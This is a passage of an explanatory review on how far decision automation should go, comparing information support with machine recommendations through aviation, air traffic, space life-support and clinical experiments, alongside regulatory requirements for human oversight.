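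Level 4 would be compatible with the panel's advice if the predefined scope contained only tasks with little uncertainty and risk. But SESAR plans for people to concentrate on situations too complex for the automation, so a controller would receive the hardest traffic after a spell of doing very little. SESAR intends to track early signs of deterioration and adapt training so that controllers keep the skills they need. It also expects controllers' qualifications to depend on how well they operate the system rather than on their knowledge of particular sectors of airspace, but the 1998 panel regarded familiarity with a sector's lasting features as a major part of a controller's mental picture.

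The milestones for 2035 are tools to install, such as speech recognition and software that predicts flight paths. They don't include an error rate or a recovery time that the system must meet before controllers give up more of the work. Controllers could therefore hand over work on schedule but still too early or too late.

Regulators mostly require that people be able to intervene, but don't specify how much the machine may decide. The 2003 edition of the FAA's design standard, since revised, required designers to keep users in command and give them an active role at every level of automation. Systems were not to depend so heavily on automation that people could no longer recover from an emergency. One rule allowed automation only if it improved performance without reducing human involvement. Read literally, it would rule out most decision automation, but the same standard included sections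 on decision aids and automatic control. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular for airlines on flightpath management relies on procedures and training, including practice in flying by hand.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) similarly requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not confine such systems to providing information, but it comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

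The American distinction between software that lists options and software that gives a single answer doesn't confine machines to information either, because a developer whose software gives a single answer faces regulation as a maker of medical devices, not a ban. So each of these bodies of law is compatible with decision automation, and each assumes that somebody can still step in. The rules mostly leave it to designers and employers to consider whether people who seldom decide will be good at stepping in.

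### When there is no time to choose

Some decisions have to happen faster than a person can make them. Parasuraman and colleagues gave the example of a nuclear reactor that lowers its control rods automatically when it detects certain serious problems. An operator could not reliably respond in time. For the same reason, the FAA's 2003 standard permits automation to veto a user's actions with no means of override only when the user has too little time to decide.

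Defenders of the limit can accept this exception and keep most of their argument. That argument is about operators who will have to recover from faults, and nobody can recover from one that does its damage in two seconds. The automatic response to such a fault has to be reliable by itself, as Bainbridge argued, but it can also be narrow. Software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency can leave the crew to decide how to run it the rest of the time.

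Some decisions must be made in seconds, which is more time than the reactor allows but too little for an unhurried choice. The collision avoidance system in an airliner tells the pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots carry out the manoeuvre. They have no time to compare alternatives, so a display of nearby traffic without a recommendation would be of little help. The permissive design makes more sense here than information support alone. It still depends on the pilots' trust, and the National Research Council panel noted that the system gave so many false alarms after its introduction that pilots at first tended to trust it less than they should have.

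Designers should be careful about treating a lack of time as unavoidable. If automation lets an airport land aircraft closer together, controllers have less time to resolve a conflict, and that shortage becomes a reason to automate the resolution as well. Someone could have decided at the start to accept fewer landings and leave controllers more time. That may be a bad trade-off for the airport, but the shortage results from a choice about capacity as well as from the speed of human thought.

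### When the machine decides better

The more serious objection is that the limit gives up good decisions that a machine would make. Suppose a machine chose treatments as well as MAI-DxO diagnosed very hard cases, and doctors chose them as well as the physicians in that comparison. The machine would err in 17 cases out of a hundred and the doctors in 64. Even if the doctors caught none of the machine's errors, each of those errors would have to do almost four times as much harm as a doctor's error before leaving the choice to doctors did less harm overall. On the figures for emergency cases, each would have to do more than two and a half times as much.

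Part of the reply is that the machine should be compared with doctors who have seen its probable diagnosis and the evidence for it, since the proposal is to give people that information. Such doctors might do nearly as well as the machine, in which case leaving the decision to them would do little harm. But they might also overrule the machine when it was right, and patients would then lose some of the benefit of the information. Finding out which happens more would require a trial that compares, on the same cases, the machine deciding alone with doctors deciding with its information.

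A hospital can also lift the limit for one task at a time. If software chooses antibiotics better than informed doctors do, the hospital can let it choose antibiotics while doctors still choose the drugs for falling blood pressure. This is close to what the panel had in mind when it tied its limit to risk and uncertainty. The hospital needs reliable evidence about each task, since a high average score can hide a group of cases that the software handles badly.

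Where a machine is far better than an informed person and its errors are no worse, the person's need for practice doesn't justify leaving the decision to them. They need another way to practice. The National Research Council panel suggested letting controllers adjust how much the machine does, partly to maintain their manual skills, and a hospital could have its doctors decide a share of cases unaided. With the error rates above, giving doctors one very hard case in ten would add almost five wrong decisions per hundred cases. Doctors could avoid these errors by practicing on simulated patients, if the skill carries over to real ones.

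## Experiments in which the automation stops and the operator takes over

Psychologists can test in a laboratory whether people recover better from a failure when they have been making the decisions themselves. They train volunteers on a simulated task, give different groups machines that do more or less of the work, and then turn the machines off. Often one group works by hand throughout, for comparison. The psychologists record speed and errors before and after the machines stop. To measure situation awareness, they can freeze the simulation at random moments and ask the volunteers what is happening in it.

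The way the automation stops affects how to interpret a poor result. If the experimenter turns it off in the middle of a run, operators have to take over a process that is already under way, and anyone who has lost track of it will struggle. If operators finish one session with the automation and begin the next without it, they have nothing to catch up on, so a poor result suggests that they have got worse at the task or have missed practice that others had.

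### Slower decisions after an expert system fails

In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by human experts. The groups differed in how much control they kept. When the expert system failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. They knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as people working by hand, but understood less well what those facts meant for their goals.

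*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the greatest loss was in a group that only had to approve what an expert system proposed. These people could see what was happening and had the final say, but they did not have to work out an answer. This fits the theory that people come to understand a situation by deciding what to do about it.

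### Thirty students and ten divisions of labour

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* separated choosing an option from carrying it out. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Thirty university students watched boxes of various colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for letting them reach the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

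The experiment had ten levels of automation, which divided four jobs between the student and the computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. These six give an idea of the range:

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Student | Student | Both |
| Batch processing | Student | Student | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Student | Computer |
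| Rigid system | Computer | Student | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each student did four ten-minute runs. In two of them, control passed to the student three times, at random intervals, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask the student about the state of the task.

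While the computer was working, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they did all the planning and choosing and the computer helped carry out the actions. They let the fewest boxes reach the centre under the rigid system and automated decision making, where the computer generated some or all of the options. So the best level depended on whether the designer cared more about dealing with many boxes or letting few reach the centre. Performance was worse when the student and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

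Students took longer to regain control after batch processing and automated decision making, and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Both levels of automation let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought that students concentrating on future boxes had ignored the present state of the system, including the fact that the computer had stopped.

The result for batch processing counts against the looser design, in which the machine does everything except decide. Students at this level devised the strategy and picked the boxes themselves but still recovered poorly, perhaps because they had made their decisions too far ahead. If Kaber and Endsley's explanation is right, designers might get a better result by having the machine carry out each decision as the operator makes it, rather than queuing it.

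When the computer made or shared the selection, students' awareness was higher in that they better understood the priorities and progress of the task. Their perception of the boxes and their ability to predict what would happen did not differ significantly between levels of automation. Kaber and Endsley suggested that students who had to select as well as monitor and plan had less time to look at the boxes.

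Under automated decision making, students understood the task relatively well but recovered from failures relatively badly. In the navigation experiment, by contrast, low awareness and slow recovery had occurred together. Kaber and Endsley measured understanding and recovery in separate runs, so they could not check whether the students who understood the task best also recovered best. But a designer who wants quick recovery should probably measure it directly rather than assume that it will follow from good answers to questions about the screen.

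Thirty students are also few for ten levels. Each did two takeover runs, for a total of sixty, or six per level if the experimenters spread them evenly. With so few runs, the lack of a significant performance difference between human and computer selection is weak evidence that no difference existed.

The experiment can show what happens as a machine takes over more of the planning, choosing and acting. It did not test how well people recover after using a machine that only informs them, because none of its ten levels provided information support alone. Whenever the computer helped to monitor, it also helped to carry out the action.

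### Diagnosing, recommending and repairing

Manzey and colleagues did include a machine that only gives the operator information. They simulated a remote space capsule's life-support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. Nine kinds of fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, could occur in its oxygen and nitrogen subsystems.

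When a fault occurred, an alarm came on, and the operator had to find the cause by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. The operator then ordered a repair from a menu and had to keep the affected subsystem stable by hand for the minute the repair took. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stayed on and the operator had to keep controlling the subsystem by hand. Operators also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

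The 56 participants were engineering students, whom the researchers divided at random into four groups of 14. One group always worked by hand. The others had different aids:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault, and the student did the rest.
- The recommendation aid named the fault and listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out.
- The repair aid named the fault, listed the actions, and performed them all once the student had confirmed.

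On the first day the students trained for up to four and a half hours and passed a test. The next day they worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults. Everybody worked by hand in the first block. The three aided groups had their aids for the next three blocks but not for the last.

All the aids improved routine performance. In the first block, the groups had diagnosed between 81% and 87% of faults correctly. The groups given an aid then reached about 100%, while the group working by hand rose only to 91%. The repair aid helped most. Its users ordered the correct repair in 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for the other two aids. They let oxygen stay outside its limits for 103 seconds, compared with 143 for the diagnosis aid and 138 for the recommendation aid, although the difference from the recommendation aid fell just short of statistical significance.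 They also reported the largest drop in workload.

Once the aids were removed, all three groups still diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and did it faster. Students who had used the diagnosis or recommendation aid were considerably better at keeping the oxygen stable by hand than in the first block, while those who had used the repair aid were slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues pooled the diagnosis and recommendation groups and compared them with the repair group. The difference was statistically significant, but they called the evidence weak.

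The students who had used the repair aid fell behind the other groups at manual control, the one task that only this aid had done for its users. Most of the gap came from improvement in the other groups, which had spent two hours practising manual control, rather than from a loss of skill among the repair aid's users.

Diagnosis did not suffer in the same way, even though all three aids had been doing it, probably because the students kept practising it. The researchers had warned them that the aids were not perfect and had to be checked, and on average they looked at 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Someone who checks a diagnosis that thoroughly is doing much of the work of making one. A doctor who accepts the software's diagnosis without looking at the patient's results would not get this practice.

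Manzey and colleagues found no sign that students who had been given a list of actions managed worse afterwards than students who had been given only a diagnosis. This bears on the dispute over single recommendations, because the first group should have done worse if reading a recommendation does as much harm as the theory suggests. But the students had little to decide. Their training had already taught them the proper response to each fault, so the list mostly saved them from having to remember it. A doctor who has to choose between two drugs for a frail patient uses more judgement, and so could lose more of it by relying on recommendations.

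The repair aid also affected how students checked diagnoses, a task it did not automate. Its diagnoses were the same as those of the other aids, yet its users accepted them sooner. For the hardest faults, students could confirm a diagnosis only by trying control actions and watching the effect, and users of the repair aid tended to skip this step. They never had to operate the controls after accepting a diagnosis, and they seem to have stopped operating them before accepting it too. Even so, when the aids gave a false diagnosis on one occasion, the repair aid's users were not significantly more likely than the others to accept it.

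Manzey and colleagues report that, by contrast, an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others with essentially the same task found better return-to-manual performance after the most automated aid. That aid repaired faults by itself unless the operator vetoed the repair during a fixed waiting period, and people used the time to check the diagnosis. If the waiting period explains the result, designers may be able to reduce the harm by giving people time to check and no reason to hurry. However, strong practice effects make the comparison hard to interpret.

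### The same task at four in the morning

The Berlin team also tried the diagnosis aid and the repair aid on tired people. Thirty-two engineering students, 16 with each aid, did one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and the order varied. As before, students worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had their aid in between.

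Students with the repair aid identified faults as quickly at night as during the day, but once it was gone, they were much slower at night than during the day. Students with the diagnosis aid were slower at night when they first got it, but losing it caused them no more difficulty at night than during the day. The statistical evidence for this pattern was borderline for the speed of diagnosis and weaker for control of the oxygen.

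Missed practice explains the slowdown less well than it explains the earlier result, because both aids diagnosed the faults but only the repair aid's users had extra trouble diagnosing them afterwards. Perhaps the repair aid made the work so light that tired students could keep up with it, but they had little energy left when they had to do the full job again. If the finding holds up, a plant manager choosing an aid for the night shift would have to weigh the fact that the one that best protects tired people's routine performance also leaves them least able to manage without it.

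At night, when they were tired, the students spent longer checking diagnoses and looked at 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% during the day. The extra checking slowed their responses to the icon.

### Automation that switches on and off

Automation can also return work to the operator by design. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), published by NASA, studied adaptive automation, which takes over part of a task when the person seems overloaded and returns it later. The automation never failed, so the study shows how people cope with frequent changes of control but provides little evidence about emergencies.

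Forty students, in five groups of eight, had to clear simulated aircraft to land before the aircraft collided or reached the airport. They could see only a small part of the radar screen at a time, through a window they moved around. Clearing an aircraft took two clicks, one to contact it and another to issue the clearance. On a second screen, the students had to correct a pointer whenever it left its safe range. An experimenter secretly switched on the automation for the aircraft task when they did much worse at correcting the pointer than in training, and switched it off when they did much better.

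One group had no automation. The other four each had help with one function:

- For acquiring information, the computer moved the window around the screen and could lock it onto an aircraft.
- For analysing information, it displayed a table of every aircraft's type, speed, direction, distance and risk of collision, in random order.
- For choosing an action, it displayed a table with the aircraft sorted by priority.
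- For carrying out the action, it issued the clearance automatically after the first click.

Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to automation switching on and off if it acquires information or carries out actions than if it analyses information or makes decisions. Their results support this conclusion better for analysis than for decisions. While the automation was on, students in the acquisition and action groups did significantly better on the pointer task than students with the analysis table, but not significantly better than students with the priority list. The action group cleared the largest share of aircraft, but this difference was only marginally significant. The acquisition and action groups also had an advantage in the comparison, because they had five aircraft on the screen at a time and the other automated groups had six. The researchers had chosen these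 numbers to even out the workload, using ratings from four people in a pilot study.

The analysis table was probably a problem because students had to read it, which took their attention from the pointer. The moving window, by contrast, saved them a search. Both are information support, so a hospital that limits its software to information could still end up with either a helpful display or another screen for the doctor to monitor.

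Automating the action did no visible harm once the automation switched off. In the second of two 20-minute runs, students in the action group cleared more aircraft by hand than students who had worked by hand all along. This seems to contradict the experiments in which people recovered badly after a machine had been acting for them. But here the automation only saved the students a click, which they were unlikely to forget how to make, and it was on for only about a quarter of the time on average, so they still got plenty of manual practice.

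### Pilots who keep the trigger

Most of these experiments used students, but Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, recruited 12 pilots with just under 100 to 5,500 hours of flying experience. In a flight simulator, they followed a path through the sky, corrected abnormal lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. They always did the flying and the monitoring by hand. In one run, the computer found the target, identified it, selected a weapon and fired. In another, it did everything up to the firing, and the pilot checked its work and released the weapon.

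Pilots who kept control of the weapon release corrected the lights and gauges faster, in 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 under full automation, but they followed the flight path less accurately. Hancock argued that the results support leaving the release to the pilot. That conclusion gives more weight to half a second of monitoring than to the loss of accuracy in flying, and the two measures don't establish which matters more. Hancock also expected pilots to find full automation more stressful, since they would be responsible for a weapon they did not control, but their workload ratings did not differ.

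Pilots flew manual runs between the automated ones, but they never had to take over from a failed system, so the experiment did not test takeover. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated run, and the pilots almost always noticed, even under full automation. They knew that the experimenter would ask them afterwards how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, and they had only six to count.

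The pilots made only part of the decision. The computer had already picked the target and the weapon, and the pilots' role was to approve its proposal, as in the permissive design. Their faster monitoring suggests that a small active part in one task can help with another, though it is unclear whether judging the proposal helped or just having something to do.

### A robotic arm that flies itself

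Li, Wickens and colleagues tested automation failures in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (2014). Their 36 participants played the part of an astronaut moving a robotic arm to a target. One kind of automation recommended camera views. Another helped control the arm's path, ranging from a display of how far the arm had strayed to an autopilot that moved the arm. In some scenarios the path control failed, and in others a hazard-avoidance system failed.

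As the automation moved to later functions, performance improved and workload fell, as long as everything worked. When the automation failed, the consequences were severe. Li and colleagues preferred a medium stage, which gave enough help in routine work and made a catastrophe easier to avoid.

Defenders of information support would predict this trade-off. But an autopilot both makes the moment-to-moment choices and controls the movement, so the results don't show which of these tasks people most needed to keep. A person who had chosen every turn while the machine controlled the movement might have recovered well when it failed.

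### Keeping the decision or keeping the controls

None of these experiments directly compared the strict design, in which the machine only provides information, with the looser one, in which it also carries out whatever the person chooses. A direct comparison would give each design to a separate group and then have the automation fail for both. The experiment with the repair aid comes close, but the aid chose the actions as well as performing them.

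The indirect evidence favours the strict design. The recommendation aid and the repair aid gave students the same diagnosis and the same list of actions, but only the students who carried out the actions themselves improved at manual control. Students under batch processing made all the decisions and still recovered poorly. The adaptive automation experiment is the exception, but in it the action was a single click that students often made themselves.

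These results may depend on how much skill the action takes. People get better at holding oxygen within its limits for a minute only by doing it. Delivering a dose that a doctor has already set takes much less skill, so a hospital could probably leave this to an ordinary pump without making its doctors less able to treat the patient. The nurses might still need to practice giving the drug without the pump.

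Another reading of the life-support experiment fits better with the theory that making decisions keeps people ready to take over. Stabilising the oxygen by hand involves a series of small decisions about which control to use and when. The repair aid took these decisions away, while the recommendation aid left many of them to the student. The apparent harm from automating the action could therefore come partly from automating decisions too small for anyone to have listed. A designer who wants to automate "only the action" should check how many such decisions it contains.

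On this evidence, people recover better when they have kept working the controls, but it is less certain that they need to have made the main choice. Endsley and Kiris's results favour leaving that choice to people, and the robotic-arm results are consistent with this. But a list of recommended actions did not detectably harm recovery in the life-support task, and students who had handed the selection of boxes to the computer understood their task better.

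### Students, short training and frequent failures

Experimenters who assign people to machines at random, as Manzey and colleagues did, can attribute a reliable difference between the groups to the machines. Accident reports don't support that inference, because the crews of highly automated aircraft differ from other crews in their training, their routes and much else. The experiments also measure routine performance and recovery in the same people, so a designer can weigh the extra speed against any loss in recovery.

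But these experiments cover only hours of use. The life-support students used their aids for two hours, the day after learning the task, so they were still improving a new skill and had no old one to lose. An expert who has supervised a machine for years might retain manual skills far better than a student who learned them the day before, or might be much further out of practice.

Professionals are scarce in other studies too. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that in a later analysis pooling 18 experiments, only four included anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Students can learn nine faults in a morning, whereas control-room operators know hundreds of ways their plant can malfunction, have procedures for many of them, and can ask a colleague.

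Failures also come much more often in the laboratory. Endsley and Kaber's students took control three times in ten minutes, and the computer in Hancock's simulator got one target in six wrong. Experimenters need many failures to collect enough data, but people who have just seen a machine fail are likely to watch it more closely. Someone whose machine has worked for three years may take far longer than these students did to notice a failure.

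## Experiments comparing recommendations with information

It is usually easier to notice that a machine has stopped than that it is still running but wrong. A wrong answer appears in the same format as a right one, so the operator gets no signal to take over. Experimenters study this problem by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong. Some people get only information from the aid, some get a recommendation, and others may work without it. If defenders of information support are right, wrong information about the situation should do less harm than a wrong recommendation.

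In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared recommendations with information in a simulated air-defence task, where participants had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. One aid identified the aircraft, and another recommended whether to engage it. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, both aids improved performance about equally when they were right, but wrong recommendations harmed performance much more than wrong identifications.

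The equal benefit matters as much as the difference in harm, because if a correct recommendation is worth no more than correct information, there is no reason to accept any extra risk to get it. But in air defence, knowing what an aircraft is largely determines what to do about it. A recommendation can add more when the right action is hard to work out from the diagnosis.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

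In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) chose a task that left people more to decide. Unlike most of the experiments on automation that stops, theirs used professionals. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute an aircraft around bad weather. They all had the same maps of current and forecast weather, and the computer calculated the fuel, flight time and best altitudes for any route they considered.

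The researchers assigned the pilots at random to three groups of ten:

- The sketching group drew their own routes, one navigation point at a time.
- The on-request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic group had both tools, and also saw a suggested route as soon as each case began. The computer had looked for a route with no turbulence and no rain.

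The sketching group came closest to information support, although the computer still recommended altitudes. No group worked without the computer. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group went the way the computer suggested. For cases 2 and 4, it counts every pilot who passed the storm on the suggested side.

| Case | Quality of the suggestion | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
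|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Best available | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Reasonable, but so was the alternative | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's help was valuable in case 2. A line of thunderstorms blocked the route, and the southern storm looked smaller, but the aircraft would face a headwind to the south and a tailwind to the north. Four pilots in the sketching group went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map.

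In case 3, the computer suggested a bad route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The route ran between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose it, compared with one of the ten in the sketching group. This difference isn't reliable, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time if the two designs had no effect on the choice.

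The pilots who took the bad route did more than obey the computer. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group. Several of them found the better western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third. They then took the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards he would have preferred the western route.

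Case 1 provides better evidence of how a suggestion changes people's thinking, because the difference between the groups was large and statistically significant. Every pilot went north of the storm. Those who drew their own route had to decide where to turn south again, so they zoomed in on the map and saw that one possible turn passed close to the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a wider path, and some said aloud that the storm might move further than predicted. Eighteen of the other twenty looked at the computer's route on the national map and accepted it. Layton and colleagues had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty in general, but they had not foreseen this case.

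This fits Bainbridge's view that operators come to understand a situation by making decisions about it. Choosing the next leg of the route made the sketching pilots look at the right part of the map, so they considered the uncertainty. But working out the route themselves did not always protect them. In case 3, one sketching pilot chose each leg separately and arrived at the same bad route without any suggestion. Another went around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues concluded that "avoid excessive automation" was too simple a rule, because people also make mistakes.

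Cases 2 and 3 together give a rough idea of the trade-off. In case 2, the automatic suggestion kept four pilots in ten off an inefficient route. In case 3, it drew three more pilots in ten onto a dangerous one. Suppose every good suggestion helped as much as the one in case 2 and every bad suggestion did as much harm as the one in case 3. Let q be the share of suggestions that are bad, and let k be how many times worse a dangerous route is than an inefficient one. Automatic suggestions are then worth having when

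0.4 × (1 − q) > 0.3 × q × k

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the computer can be wrong up to 57% of the time and still be useful. If a dangerous route is ten times worse, the limit falls to about 12%, and if it is a hundred times worse, to about 1.3%. There were too few pilots for these percentages to guide a real design.

### Ice on the aircraft

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of aid under time pressure. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had a status display, which described the icing, another had a command display, which gave instructions for responding to it, and the third had neither. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so following the wrong instruction may make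 things worse.

Pilots handled the icing better with either display than with no display when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance with inaccurate information was especially large for pilots using the command display and for unfamiliar kinds of icing.

Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition is stricter than necessary. If pilots respond faster to a correct command than to a correct description, a command display that is wrong once in ten thousand approaches could still prevent more accidents than it causes. At the error rates researchers usually test in simulators, though, the advice seems right.

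The result is also evidence against assuming that information support is safe, because pilots given a wrong description of the ice were worse off than pilots given none.

### Ranked lists and single answers

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested several forms of advice that other experiments had left out. Eighteen people had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. The information aid listed the possible pairings with relevant facts, such as distances. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one showed only the best three, and one showed only the best. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

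When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did without them. At 80% reliability, wrong advice from any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60% reliability, people lost accuracy with both the information aid and the decision aids.

The ranked list is the most interesting of these because it showed every possible pairing, yet a wrong ranking still did more harm than wrong information. The FDA's rules separate lists from single answers, but on this evidence the distinction between ranked and unranked lists may matter more. Designers who want people to compare the options for themselves should be careful about ranking those options.

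The results at the two levels of reliability are harder to interpret. Perhaps people trusted the 80% reliable aids enough to stop checking them, so the form of the advice mattered, while the 60% reliable aids caused trouble in any form. If so, as machines improve beyond 80%, each error should still do less harm when the machine gives information rather than a recommendation. But with only two levels tested, the experiment can't show whether errors would be rare enough to outweigh this advantage in a machine that is right 99% of the time.

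### Evidence without an answer

An AI system that recommends an action can often give reasons for it. Researchers hoped that people would use the reasons to catch the system's mistakes. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations and similar additions have had inconsistent effects across studies. Some researchers have therefore tried giving people the reasons without the recommendation.

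*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI help. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions than people without help. People who saw only the explanation and had to reach the decision themselves also did better than people without help, and only they learned from the help. Because the formats were tested in separate experiments, the results are weaker evidence about which one produces the best decisions.

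*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared three formats more directly. The first gave people a recommendation, the second gave them an explanation without a recommendation, and the third let them examine the evidence for and against each possible answer. People made more accurate decisions with the third format and relied less on the machine, but they were also slightly more likely than people with recommendations to reject the machine when it was right.

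The difference between the last two formats may arise because a one-sided explanation reveals the program's diagnosis. If a program lists only the reasons for suspecting sepsis, a doctor can guess its diagnosis even if the word "sepsis" never appears. The diagnosis is harder to guess if the program lists evidence for and against sepsis, heart failure and internal bleeding. Removing the recommendation but keeping a one-sided explanation may therefore change less than it seems.

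### Making people decide first

Another approach keeps the recommendation but delays it. In an experiment with 199 participants, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. People either made their own decision before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, or had to wait for it. The experiment also included ordinary recommendations with explanations.

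People who used these formats were less likely to follow the AI's wrong recommendations than people who got the ordinary recommendations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the formats that reduced this mistake the most. The formats also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't. If a hospital introduced a decide-first rule, the doctors who most needed it might therefore dislike it and benefit least.

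The flight-planning experiment gives reason to doubt that showing suggestions only on request is enough protection. In case 1, pilots who had to ask for a route chose the computer's route as often as pilots who saw it automatically. They were using the computer to produce a route rather than to check one they had already worked out. Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the computer's should prevent this more reliably than requiring them to ask for it.

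Deciding first has its own drawback, because people may defend an answer once they have given it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a second opinion can fail to influence experts who have already formed a judgement. The delay would then make doctors less likely to follow the machine's advice, whether it is good or bad. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether the doctor or the machine makes more mistakes, and doctors make more on an increasing number of tasks.

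### Eight kinds of help for sepsis

Sivaraman and colleagues made the comparison in intensive care. Most AI tools for treating sepsis recommend a treatment plan, and hospitals have not adopted them, partly because doctors find that the recommendations don't fit how they make decisions. The researchers designed eight kinds of AI-derived information, which they call reasoning cues, including unusual features of a case, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan. They interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, then gave 25 physicians various combinations of cues and had them think aloud while deciding how to treat complex cases.

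In one of the prototypes, for each treatment plan the doctor selected, the software predicted the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug and showed how often clinicians had chosen that plan for similar patients. This design combines information support with deciding first, because the doctor has to think of a plan before seeing the figures for it. It also gives doctors information at the stage where they compare treatments, which a display of diagnoses does not.

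Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, some led them to consider alternatives, and others led them to prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued a cue when it supported the right part of the decision, fitted what they were trying to do at the time, and added to what they already knew. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend aiming such help at tasks where practice varies and clinicians have a lot of discretion.

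This study explains how doctors use different formats, but it doesn't show which format leads to the best treatment. The answers would be difficult to score, because even experts are uncertain when to give a sepsis patient more fluid and when to start a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Case 4 of the flight-planning experiment had the same difficulty. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but a third of the pilots preferred to stay further from the storm, and neither choice was a mistake. In decisions like these, a recommendation may do harm by replacing the operator's view of how much risk is acceptable with the designer's, and no experimenter would count that harm as an error.

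### How far the older results apply to present AI

The aids in the older experiments were crude by present standards. In 1994, Layton and colleagues thought full automation of flight planning infeasible for the foreseeable future because no program could reason adequately about uncertain weather and conflicting goals. A current system could account for many ways a storm might develop, and might never have suggested the route between the two thunderstorms.

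Pilots accepted the route because a finished answer let them skip the step that would have made them look closely at the storm. This explanation is less likely to be out of date, because it concerns people rather than software. A better program would also let pilots skip that step, and its rarer mistakes might be harder to detect.

The value of a correct recommendation has changed more. Crocoll and Coury's participants gained no more from a recommendation than from an identification, so information was the better choice at any error rate. When a machine chooses better than an informed expert, withholding its choice leads to worse decisions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews research on people working with AI and reports that, on judgement and decision tasks, the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone. This finding counts against both information support and recommendations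 that a person can refuse, since in both designs the person may override a machine that is right, but it doesn't show which design reduces performance more.

A more convincing test would give experts a strong current system's output both as recommendations and as information, on cases with known outcomes, and would use the system's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and they are usually too frequent to show the total harm in ordinary use.

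### Filters and highlights that steer the choice

The most serious objection to limiting machines to information is that selecting what to show, emphasise and leave out already influences the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems rank paths and format options in ways that make some futures seem more desirable and reachable, and others harder to notice. Ji says this can happen even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure. The argument is philosophical, not experimental, and concerns choices such as careers, but the mechanism would apply equally to the information on a doctor's screen.

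In Case 3 of the flight-planning experiment, the computer automatically looked for a route with no turbulence and no rain, and found the dangerous eastern one. When pilots changed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, it found the western one. A computer that made no recommendations and hid every route exceeding the limits would have hidden the western route under the original settings. The pilot would then have made the final choice without seeing the better option.

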